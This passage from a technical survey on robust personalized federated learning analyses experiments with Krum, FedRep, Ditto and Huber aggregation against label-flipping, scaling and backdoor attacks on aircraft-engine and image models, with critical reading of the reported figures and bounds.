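In the experiments with personal heads described so far, the attackers tried to lower everyone's accuracy. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, also tested an attacker that makes the model fail only on inputs that carry a hidden pattern. Their clients are four operators who jointly train a model to predict when aircraft engines will fail. The researchers combined FedRep with Krum as a defense.

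### The engine data

The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that wear out until they fail. *FedCMAPSS* (Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues, 2026) explains that its four subsets differ in flight conditions and types of fault. Mitra and colleagues mainly used FD001, where only the high-pressure compressor wears out, and FD003, where the fan can wear out too. They divided each subset's 100 training engines between two clients, so two of the four clients have no fan faults in their training data.

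The model reads 17 sensors over 30 cycles of engine use. One head predicts how many cycles remain, capped at 125, and a second predicts whether the engine will fail within 30 cycles. The second head is called a fault classifier, but it doesn't distinguish compressor faults from fan faults. The shared layers, which Mitra and colleagues call the encoder, have 29,888 parameters, and the two heads have 65 each. All four clients take part in each of the 50 rounds. With FedRep, each client trains both heads for one epoch and then the encoder for one.

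### What personal heads gained without attackers

Errors here are root-mean-square errors in cycles. Clients training alone had an average error of 17.92, and a model trained on the pooled data had 13.77. FedRep reached 15.02, which closes $(17.92-15.02)/(17.92-13.77)$, or about 70%, of that gap. Of two methods that keep a common model, one that penalizes clients for drifting from it closed 21% of the gap, and one that changes the clients' weights in the average closed 10%.

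FedAvg had an error of 17.95, no better than training alone, but this comes from a single run. In the attack experiments, five runs of FedAvg without attackers averaged 16.59, which would close 32% of the gap.

The 70% figure also combines errors measured on different test data, because Mitra and colleagues tested each FedRep client on its own subset but the reference models on both subsets together. They also give rough errors of 15 and 18 for local training on FD001 and FD003. If these are the clients' errors on their own subsets, local training averages 16.5, central training on each subset averages 13.7, and FedRep closes about half of the gap between them.

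With personal heads, the four clients' encoder updates pointed in similar directions. A variant of FedRep that separates clients with dissimilar updates kept all four in one group in every run. This is consistent with the theory that fitted heads make honest clients' updates similar, but Mitra and colleagues didn't measure the similarity without personal heads.

### Label flipping and scaled updates

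Mitra and colleagues tested five attacks against four aggregation rules, all with a common model. In label flipping, one client reverses the labels for imminent failure and leaves the labels on other cycles correct. In the two scaling attacks, a client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by $-2$ or $-10$. In the coordinated attack, two clients each do this with their own update. The fifth is the targeted attack.

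The table gives the average error over five runs. Trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median share a column because with four clients both average the two middle values of each parameter.

| Attack | Mean | Trimmed mean or coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Flipped labels, one client | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| Update times $-2$, one client | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
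| Update times $-10$, one client | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Update times $-10$, two clients | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| Targeted attack, one client | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |

If all four clients computed the same update and one sent $-10$ times its own, the mean would be $(3-10)/4=-1.75$ times that update, and training would run backwards. If that client sent $-2$ times its update instead, the mean would still be a quarter of the honest update. The error of 73.60 therefore suggests that the honest updates differ enough to partly cancel one another.

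Krum has the same error, 23.81, in three rows. This would happen if it never picked the malicious client, because the model then wouldn't depend on what that client sends. Krum compares distances, so a scaled update loses because it is far from the others, contrary to Mitra and colleagues' explanation that scaling doesn't affect Krum's ranking. The error is an average of five runs, four of which ended near 19 and one near 41.

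Against flipped labels, Krum does worse than the coordinate-wise median here, and it does worse than the plain mean in two further experiments. With six clients, the error was 19.23 for Krum and 18.60 for the mean. With four clients on the other two subsets, FD002 and FD004, which have six flight conditions, the error was 31.54 for Krum and 28.13 for the mean. None of these runs used personal heads, which could in theory compensate for a complete reversal of two labels.

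### A targeted attack that accuracy does not reveal

In the targeted attack, usually called a *backdoor*, the malicious client adds a hidden pattern to some of its training examples and labels them as healthy. The client wants the model to classify an engine as healthy whenever the pattern is present, even if the engine is about to fail. Mitra and colleagues measure success as the share of nearly failed test engines that the model classifies as healthy once the pattern is added.

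Under the mean, the attack succeeded in 94.9% of cases, while the error on ordinary data rose only from 16.59 to 16.86. The failure warnings also looked normal on ordinary data, with an F1 score of 0.891, so a server that checks only ordinary test data would accept this model. On data with the pattern, the F1 score was 0.093.

Mitra and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test on five pairs of runs ($p=0.625$) to support the claim that the error didn't change. With five pairs, that test can't give a two-sided $p$ below 0.0625, so it couldn't have detected a difference at the usual 5% level. Better evidence is that the difference, 0.27 cycles, is smaller than the variation between runs. They recommend also testing models on data that contain a pattern, but this only works if the server can approximate the attacker's pattern.

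Krum reduced the success rate to 6.4%, and the coordinate-wise median reduced it to 49.8%. This rate also counts failures that a model trained without attackers would have missed anyway. Mitra and colleagues don't report the rate for such a model, so it is unclear how much of the 6.4% the attack caused.

### Why personal heads alone did not protect honest clients

With FedRep and the plain mean, the attack still succeeded in 63.3% of cases on the honest clients' models, compared with 61.6% on the attacker's own. The honest clients had trained their heads only on clean data, so the attack must have reached them through the encoder. If the encoder produces the same features for a failing engine with the pattern as for a healthy engine, a head trained to recognize healthy engines will classify the failing one as healthy.

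The success rate varied from 14% to 100% between runs. In each run, Mitra and colleagues kept the model from the round with the best score on the test data, and this round varied. The success rate was 14% for the model from round 11, 60% for round 21, 61% for round 35, 100% for round 45 and 81% for round 47. Mitra and colleagues conclude that the lower rates come from stopping early, before the encoder had fully learned the pattern, and not from protection by the heads. Sorrenti and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by always scoring the model from the last round.

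Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in an earlier study of image data, *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. They found that FedRep kept the success rate of most backdoor attacks below 10%, and that of the strongest below 20%. The attacks again had no visible effect on ordinary accuracy. The encoder had learned the pattern here too, since images with it formed their own cluster among the features, but the honest heads had not learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's chosen class.

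The attacker in those experiments had much less influence because it sent at most 1% of all updates, compared with 25% in the engine experiments. It took part in every tenth round, alongside 9 or 19 honest clients. The image tasks also had 10 or 62 classes, while the engine heads all make the same yes-or-no prediction, which probably makes it easier for one change to the encoder to cause errors in all of them.

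In another experiment, Qin and colleagues found that clean heads aren't always enough for images either. They took models trained with FedAvg under attack, gave each client a new last layer and trained it on the client's own data. One attack's success rate fell from 76.5% to 6.4% with a small network, but only from 89.2% to 39.3% with a larger one.

### Krum on the encoder, with private heads

The combined defense works like BR-MTRL with Krum. The server applies Krum to the changes in the clients' encoders, and the heads stay private.

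Krum reduced the attack's success rate on honest clients from 63.3% to 2.8%. The rate on the attacker's own model was 2.7%, so the protection comes from a cleaner encoder and not from the heads. The selected models came from rounds 14 to 22, earlier than most of those without Krum, so early stopping may have helped here as well. But it can't explain the whole drop, because the attack's success rate was 60% on a model from round 21 without Krum and 4% on one from round 22 with Krum.

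Mitra and colleagues argue that the combination is more robust than Krum with a common model, but the results of their repetitions in other settings don't support this. The table shows the attack's success rate as a percentage.

| Setting | Mean, common model | Krum, common model | Krum, personal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Six clients | 45.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Four clients, six flight conditions | 99.9 | 16.1 | 14.7 |

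With six clients, the combination does slightly worse than Krum alone. In the other two rows, its lead is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of Krum alone (10.0 and 12.5 points).

Krum's protection makes FedRep considerably less accurate. Under the targeted attack, FedRep had an error of 15.79 with the mean and 17.63 with Krum. By Mitra and colleagues' own measure, FedRep still closes 51% of the gap between local and central training with the mean but only 7% with Krum, though they call the loss modest. If local training averages an error of 16.5 on the clients' own subsets, clients would have been more accurate training alone than with Krum, and another client's attack couldn't have reached them.

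They attribute the decline in performance to the small encoder and expect a larger one to reduce it, but they didn't test this. Switching to Krum worsened the common model about as much even without an attack (from 16.59 to 18.65), so using one client's update per round probably causes much of the decline.

### One attacker in four, and two in four

Krum's guarantee requires $n\ge 2f+3$, so at least five clients for one attacker and seven for two. Mitra and colleagues point out that neither four-client case meets this requirement. They set $f=1$ in both cases because $f=2$ would leave $4-2-2=0$ neighbors to compare.

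With $f=1$, each update's score is its squared distance to its nearest neighbor, so the two clients whose updates are closest together always tie for the lowest score. Krum's usual rule breaks the tie in favor of the lower-numbered client. The attacker was client 3, so Krum could select its update only if that update and client 4's were the closest pair. If the attacker had been client 1, Krum would have selected its update whenever it was in the closest pair.

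The same calculation explains why Krum still worked with two attackers. Suppose the four clients' honest updates are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3, and the last two clients multiply theirs by $-10$. They send $-9$ and $-13$, which are 4 apart, while the two remaining honest updates are 0.2 apart, so Krum picks 1.0. Scaling increased the distance between the attackers' updates tenfold, from 0.4 to 4. If both had sent $-10$, that distance would have been zero and Krum would have picked $-10$.

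Krum rejected two attackers who scaled their updates separately, but this does not show that it can withstand half the clients working together. If two of the four clients send one vector and the other two send another, no rule can identify the honest pair from the updates alone.

The error was almost the same with one scaling attacker (23.81) as with two (23.97), probably because Krum was already relying on the two FD001 clients with only one. Once client 3 attacks, client 4 is the only honest client with FD003 data and has no similar neighbor. The common model would then learn almost nothing from engines with fan faults. This explanation is a guess, because Mitra and colleagues don't report how often Krum chose each client.

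With one attacker among the four clients, the slightly modified Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* has a squared error of at most $6(1+\frac12)=9$ times the variance of the honest updates. With two attackers, this bound is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

With six clients and one attacker, the original condition on the number of clients holds. But the proof by Blanchard and colleagues also assumes a common distribution, which the division by fault type violates, so even this result is only an observation and not guaranteed by the proof. Krum also withstood two scaling attackers among six clients, with an error of 20.6, compared with 37.3 for the coordinate-wise median and 84.0 for the trimmed mean, which failed completely.

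### What the experiments leave out

The FedRep experiments included only the targeted attack, with one attacker. Mitra and colleagues tested flipped labels, scaled updates and two attackers only with a common model, so they provide no evidence that the combined defense works when two of the four clients are malicious.

The engines and the hidden pattern are both simulated, and Mitra and colleagues did not check the pattern against readings from real engines. The pattern stayed the same throughout, and the attacker did not try to keep its update close to an honest one. With four clients, the attacker's update would need to be close to only one other client's update. Mitra and colleagues make no claim about such attackers, and they cite a backdoor confined to a few layers that got past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

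They also didn't test the geometric median, although its guarantee covers one attacker among four clients. A backdoor may need only a small change to the encoder, so the guarantee doesn't rule one out. But the median would use all three honest clients' updates in every round, so it might lose less accuracy than Krum.

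## Collaborating less as the malicious share grows

In the engine experiments, Krum reduced accuracy so much that the operators might have done better by each training alone. A client can also choose a level of collaboration between training alone and sharing one model with the others. The more its model depends on other clients, the more it gains from their data and the more damage attackers can do to it.

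### Two ways to set the degree of collaboration

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, gave every client a complete model of its own, $v_i$, alongside a common model $w$. The client minimizes

$$F_i(v_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_i-w\|^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the loss on its own data. With $\lambda=0$ it trains alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it ends up with the common model. In each round, a sampled client trains a copy of $w$ as in FedAvg and returns the change. It also takes some gradient steps on $v_i$, with $w$ fixed at the value it received, and keeps the result. Attackers can reach $v_i$ only through $w$.

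A one-parameter case shows how much an attack on the global model $w$ shifts a client's personal model $v_i$. If $F_i(v)=\frac12(v-u_i)^2$, the best personal model is $(u_i+\lambda w)/(1+\lambda)$. An attack that moves $w$ by $D$ moves $v_i$ by $\lambda D/(1+\lambda)$, which is 9% of $D$ for $\lambda=0.1$ and 67% for $\lambda=2$. A small $\lambda$ weakens the attack but doesn't limit how far it can move $v_i$, because the squared penalty pulls harder the further $w$ moves.

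Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, mix losses instead of penalizing distance. Client $i$ tries to minimize

$$(1-c)\,\mathcal L_i(\theta_i)+c\,\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}\mathcal L_j(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is its complete personal model, $\mathcal L_j$ is the average loss on client $j$'s training data, and $c$ is the collaboration level, from 0 (alone) to 1 (one common goal for everybody). The client can't compute the second part because it doesn't know who is honest. Instead it sends $\theta_i$ to all the others, receives their gradients at that point, and combines these with its own gradient by a robust rule. With 20 clients, one step for everybody takes 380 messages with gradients, while training a common model takes 20. Allouah and colleagues use this algorithm to study the problem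 and say that it isn't efficient.

FedRep and BR-MTRL fix how much clients collaborate in each layer, so a client has no $\phi$ of its own to use if attackers damage the shared one. Ditto and the interpolated loss let a client collaborate less in every layer, but the client then has to fit many more parameters to its own few examples.

### Ditto at different malicious shares

Li and colleagues tested Ditto against three attacks. In the first, malicious clients train on random labels, or on reversed labels if there are only two classes. In the second, they send random numbers with mean zero instead of a trained update. In the third, called model replacement, they scale up a harmful update until it dominates the average.

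Malicious shares are fractions of all clients, and the table's accuracies are percentages averaged over the honest clients. FEMNIST here has 62 classes and 205 clients, each a single writer. StackOverflow has 400 clients, each a user of the programming forum, and the model predicts tags from a list of 500. Each Ditto client chose its own $\lambda$ on FEMNIST, while all used $\lambda=0.05$ on StackOverflow.

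| Data and method | No attack | Random labels, 20% | Random labels, 50% | Random labels, 80% | Random updates, 20% | Random updates, 50% | Random updates, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, mean | 80.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 57.4 | 77.4 | 70.3 | 63.6 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 71.7 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 60.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| FEMNIST, Ditto | 83.4 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| FEMNIST, each client alone | 62.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.7 |
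| StackOverflow, mean | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| StackOverflow, Krum | 15.4 | 15.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| StackOverflow, Ditto | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 31.2 |
| StackOverflow, each client alone | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.9 |

Krum may have collapsed on FEMNIST under random updates because it picked those updates, which would have left the model almost untrained. Krum easily rejects strong noise added to a trained copy, but in this attack malicious clients sent random numbers instead of training. The numbers were probably small, since the plain mean still reached 70% with half the clients malicious. Small random updates all lie near zero and therefore near one another, while honest writers' updates differ. Random labels may also have produced updates more alike than those of honest writers.

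### Training alone as the baseline

Most of Ditto's robustness on StackOverflow comes from not depending on other clients. As the share of clients with random labels rises from 20% to 80%, Krum falls from 15.0% to 0.2%, while Ditto stays above 31%. A client that ignores all the others scores between 31.1% and 31.9% in the same runs. Ditto's lead over that client shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.2, and at 80% Ditto is 0.6 points behind.

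The common model was a poor choice for these users to begin with, since it reached only half the accuracy of training alone when nobody attacked. A perfect aggregation rule would have brought it back to about 15.5%. So comparing Ditto with Krum here mainly compares personal models with a common one. (When each client chose its own $\lambda$, Ditto did reach 35.9% with 80% random labels, 4 points above training alone, but at the two smaller shares its lead was about a point or less.)

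FEMNIST gives better evidence that honest clients still gain from the common model under attack. Ditto's lead over training alone is 20.6 points without attackers. When malicious clients use random labels, the lead shrinks to 18.2, 13.5 and 6.5 points as their share grows to four in five.

Clients have no reason to take part if a defence does worse than training alone. Krum did worse in every FEMNIST and StackOverflow run with random labels or random updates, and in the corresponding runs on Fashion-MNIST, where each of 500 clients had five classes. The gap on Fashion-MNIST could be small (86.4% against 87.4% with 20% random labels). Krum did beat training alone on CelebA, a yes-or-no task on photographs of celebrities, by 81.0% to 69.0% with 20% reversed labels. On CelebA, clients who trained alone were far behind the common model even without an attack.

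Model replacement is Ditto's weak point and suits Krum better. The figures are again for FEMNIST, in per cent.

| Method | 10% malicious | 15% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.7 | 48.7 | 36.4 |
| Krum | 69.9 | 71.9 | 64.8 |
| Ditto | 68.5 | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| Each client alone | 62.2 | 62.1 | 62.0 |

When 20% of clients are malicious, Ditto no longer beats training alone. This fits the one-parameter case, in which a large enough shift of $w$ substantially changes a client's personalized model even when $\lambda$ is small. Krum discards an outlying update that would cause such a shift.

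The two methods can be combined, because Ditto works with any rule for computing $w$ on the server. On CelebA, with 20% of clients attempting model replacement, Ditto reached 68.9% accuracy, Multi-Krum 43.0% and the combination 71.3%. With 80% of clients sending random updates, well above any rule's breakdown point, the combination reached 88.5%, compared with 70.8% for Ditto and 61.7% for Multi-Krum. Li and colleagues suggest that personal models can benefit from the common model early in training, before attackers have corrupted it, which may explain this result.

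### How the best level falls with the malicious share

*Ditto* includes a formula for the best $\lambda$ in a simple problem where each client estimates one number. Honest clients' true values scatter around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$ and malicious ones with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. Each client has $m$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The best setting is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\tau^2+\frac{f}{n-1}\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)} .$$

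With 100 clients and $\tau_a=10\tau$, $\lambda^*$ falls by 17% when 20 clients are malicious and by a third when 50 are. The reduction is small because these attackers scatter around the same centre as the other clients, so their deviations largely cancel in the mean.

Allouah and colleagues allow attackers to send anything. In their version, a client computes the average $\hat y_i$ of its $m$ examples and then uses $(1-c)\,\hat y_i+c\,F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n)$, where $F$ is an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, so that $\kappa$ limits how far attackers can shift its output. If there are many honest clients, their bound on the expected squared error is approximately

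$$3\left[(1-c)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+c^2\left(\kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+h_i^2+\kappa\Delta^2\right)\right].$$

Here $h_i$ is the distance from the client's true mean to the average of all honest clients' true means, and $\Delta^2$ is the average of the squared distances $h_j^2$. The first term is the error from having only $m$ examples, which collaboration reduces. Collaboration adds the other three: $h_i^2$ because the others have different data, and the two terms with $\kappa$ because attackers can hide among the honest clients' random and real differences. The bound is smallest at

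$$c^*=\frac{\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/m+h_i^2+\kappa\Delta^2}.$$

For their simulations, Allouah and colleagues used 600 clients with 20 examples each, $\sigma=15$, and true means that vary between clients with a standard deviation of 2. So $\sigma^2/m=225/20=11.25$, and $h_i^2$ and $\Delta^2$ are both about 4. They set $\kappa$ to its best possible value, $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 malicious clients, $\kappa=100/400=0.25$ and

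$$c^*=\frac{11.25}{1.25\cdot 11.25+4+0.25\cdot4}=0.59 .$$

The table repeats this calculation for other shares. The errors are the values in the square brackets of the bound.

| Malicious clients | $\kappa$ | Best $c$ | Error alone | Error at the best $c$ | Error at $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 600 | 0 | 0.74 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 (8%) | 0.1 | 0.67 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 (17%) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
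| 150 (25%) | 0.5 | 0.49 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 200 (33%) | 1 | 0.37 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| 250 (42%) | 2.5 | 0.21 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 42.1 |

Full collaboration becomes worse than training alone at a malicious share of about 24%, but the best $c$ still halves the error at 25%. Allouah and colleagues also found that the right $c$ halved the error compared with the local estimate when 150 malicious clients reversed the sign of their values. They used nearest-neighbor mixing followed by the trimmed mean and averaged 20 runs.

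As the client's own estimate gets noisier, $c^*$ approaches $1/(1+\kappa)$. With 100 malicious clients this limit is 0.8, so a client should keep some weight on its own data, however poor the data are.

The best $c$ depends heavily on $\kappa$. When a quarter of the clients are malicious, the proven values of $\kappa$ for Krum and the geometric median are both 9, which would lower the best $c$ from 0.49 to 0.07. These values are worst-case limits, so a client that relied on them would collaborate far too little against a mild attack.

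### When full collaboration loses in classification

For two-class problems, Allouah and colleagues bound how much worse client $i$'s model is on new data than the best possible model for that client. After $T$ steps, with high probability, the gap is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2L}\Big)^{T}\frac{L}{\mu}\,\mathcal L_0+\frac{5L\kappa G^2}{\mu^2}\,c^2+2c\,\Phi+4\beta\sqrt{\frac{\big(1-c+\frac{c}{n-f}\big)^2}{m}+\frac{c^2}{m(n-f)}} .$$

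- The first term shrinks with more training. $\mathcal L_0$ is the excess loss at the start, and $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the losses.
- The second is the attackers' contribution. $G^2$ limits the variance of the honest clients' gradients, as in the bound for a common model. Halving $c$ cuts this term to a quarter.
- $\Phi$ is a limit on how much any model's expected loss can differ between the client's own data and the honest clients' combined data.
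- The last term comes from limited data. It falls from $4\beta/\sqrt m$ for a client alone to about $4\beta/\sqrt{m(n-f)}$ with full collaboration, where $\beta$ grows with the flexibility of the model.

Ignoring constants and logarithms and putting $f/n$ in place of $\kappa$, they get

$$c^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $P$ (the pseudo-dimension) measures the model's flexibility. If $\Phi$ is larger than $\sqrt{P/m}$, the client should train alone even when nobody attacks. Otherwise, full collaboration loses to a smaller $c$ as soon as $(f/n)\,G^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi$. Take $\sqrt{P/m}=0.3$, $\Phi=0.1$ and $G^2=1$. Full collaboration is then best up to a malicious share of 20%, and at 40% the best $c$ is 0.5. With $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$ instead of $f/n$, it would be only 0.1 at 40%, so the short formula is too optimistic near one half.

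The theorem requires strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. The formula also works poorly for them in practice. A network with millions of weights and a few hundred examples has a $\sqrt{P/m}$ far above 1, so full collaboration is optimal under the formula at almost any malicious share unless $G^2$ is very large.

In experiments, full collaboration can nevertheless fail for neural networks. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and a logistic regression that recognizes phishing websites. Each experiment had 20 clients, and the malicious ones reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested every client on data with its own mix of classes and repeated each run five times. With nine malicious clients, full collaboration scored below 50% on the clients' own test data. The trimmed mean then uses only two of the 20 values, because it drops the nine largest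 and the nine smallest.

On MNIST, an intermediate $c$ gave the best accuracy when there were three or six malicious clients and few examples per client. The phishing data showed the same effect with three malicious clients, and the malicious share at which training alone overtook the robust common model fell as clients had more data, as the theory predicts. Most of these results are curves, so the best $c$ is easier to read from them than the accuracy it gains.

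### The Huber function between mean and median

Personal models can also be combined with a common one that the server protects by a rule other than Krum or the geometric median. In 2025, Zhang, He and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed a method in which clients train local models with the help of a global one, and the server combines what they send using the *Huber function*:

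$$H_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\frac12\|u\|^2 & \text{if }\|u\|\le \tau,\\[2pt] \tau\|u\|-\frac12\tau^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a server chooses the point $z$ that minimizes $\sum_i H_\tau(u_i-z)$, each update pulls $z$ with a strength equal to its distance from $z$, capped at the threshold $\tau$. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the geometric median.

The seven clients from the section on Krum illustrate the compromise. The mean of the honest clients is 1.4, and the table gives each rule's output under the two attacks, with $\tau=0.5$.

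| Malicious updates | Mean | Huber | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 4.14 | 1.63 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.1 |

Huber aggregation is almost as good as the median against distant attackers and almost as good as the mean against nearby ones. However, its threshold $\tau$ must suit how far honest updates scatter, so Zhang and colleagues let it adapt during training. Zhao et al. studied Huber aggregation for one common model in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* and found that it doesn't need precise knowledge of the malicious share.

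Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses, with an error that depends on the attacks, the randomness of the gradients and how often clients communicate. In their abstract, they claim to train neural networks better than existing methods but don't name Krum or the geometric median among those methods. It is unclear whether the Huber rule would do better on the shared layers in BR-MTRL.

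Clients could use the same function in their own objective. If Ditto's penalty were $\lambda H_\tau(v_i-w)$, the common model could pull a client with strength at most $\lambda\tau$. In the one-parameter case, $v_i$ would then stay within $\lambda\tau$ of the client's own optimum, however far attackers moved $w$. *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses infimal convolution to control the difference between local models and a reference model. Applied to the distance and the squared distance, this operation gives the Huber function.

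### Choosing a level without knowing f

A client can't compute $c^*$, because it doesn't know $f$ or how its data differ from everyone else's. Instead, it can set aside some of its own examples, train with several levels of collaboration, and keep the model that does best on those examples. If attackers have ruined the common model, the versions that depend on it heavily will do badly. Including $\lambda=0$ among the candidates should keep the client from ending up much worse than if it had trained alone.

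In Ditto, a client can train personal models with several values of $\lambda$ against the same $w$ without extra communication, because $w$ doesn't depend on the personal models. In the algorithm of Allouah and colleagues, the other clients compute gradients at the client's own model, so each additional value of $c$ requires another full training run involving all the clients.

Ditto's clients chose $\lambda$ in roughly this way, but they also knew whether the attack was "strong", which Li and colleagues defined as model replacement with updates scaled more than tenfold, or any other attack by more than half the clients. This gave them some information about $f$. Under strong attacks, clients typically chose among 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise among 0.1, 1 and 2. Neither list included zero, which may be why Ditto did slightly worse than training alone on FEMNIST with 20% model replacement.

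The choice was usually almost as accurate as the best single $\lambda$ a server could have picked if it had known which clients were honest. With half the FEMNIST clients on random labels, the choice reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the best single $\lambda$. The gap was larger when half the clients sent random updates (70.0% compared with 74.3%).

Clients with little data have the most to gain from collaboration but are the least able to judge how much to collaborate. Li and colleagues reserved 8% of each client's examples to choose $\lambda$, so a client with 100 examples had eight for this purpose. A measured accuracy of 80% on eight examples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the client can't distinguish a good $\lambda$ from a mediocre one. Clients with fewer than four reserved examples used a fixed $\lambda$. Validation on clean data also can't reveal a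 backdoor.

A client could also give each collaborator a separate weight. *Personalized learning with the existence of harmful workers* (Erraji) trains these weights together with the model. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner et al., 2023) groups clients by the similarity of their gradients and trains within the groups, with guarantees that hold when some clients are malicious. Both approaches let a client rely more on others with similar data, but it could still end up relying on an attacker that imitates them.

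The natural counterpart for BR-MTRL would be to give each client a private copy $\phi_i$ and penalize its distance from the shared $\phi$ that Krum or the geometric median produces. A large penalty would give the existing BR-MTRL, and with no penalty each client would train alone. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to methods that share only some of a model's layers.
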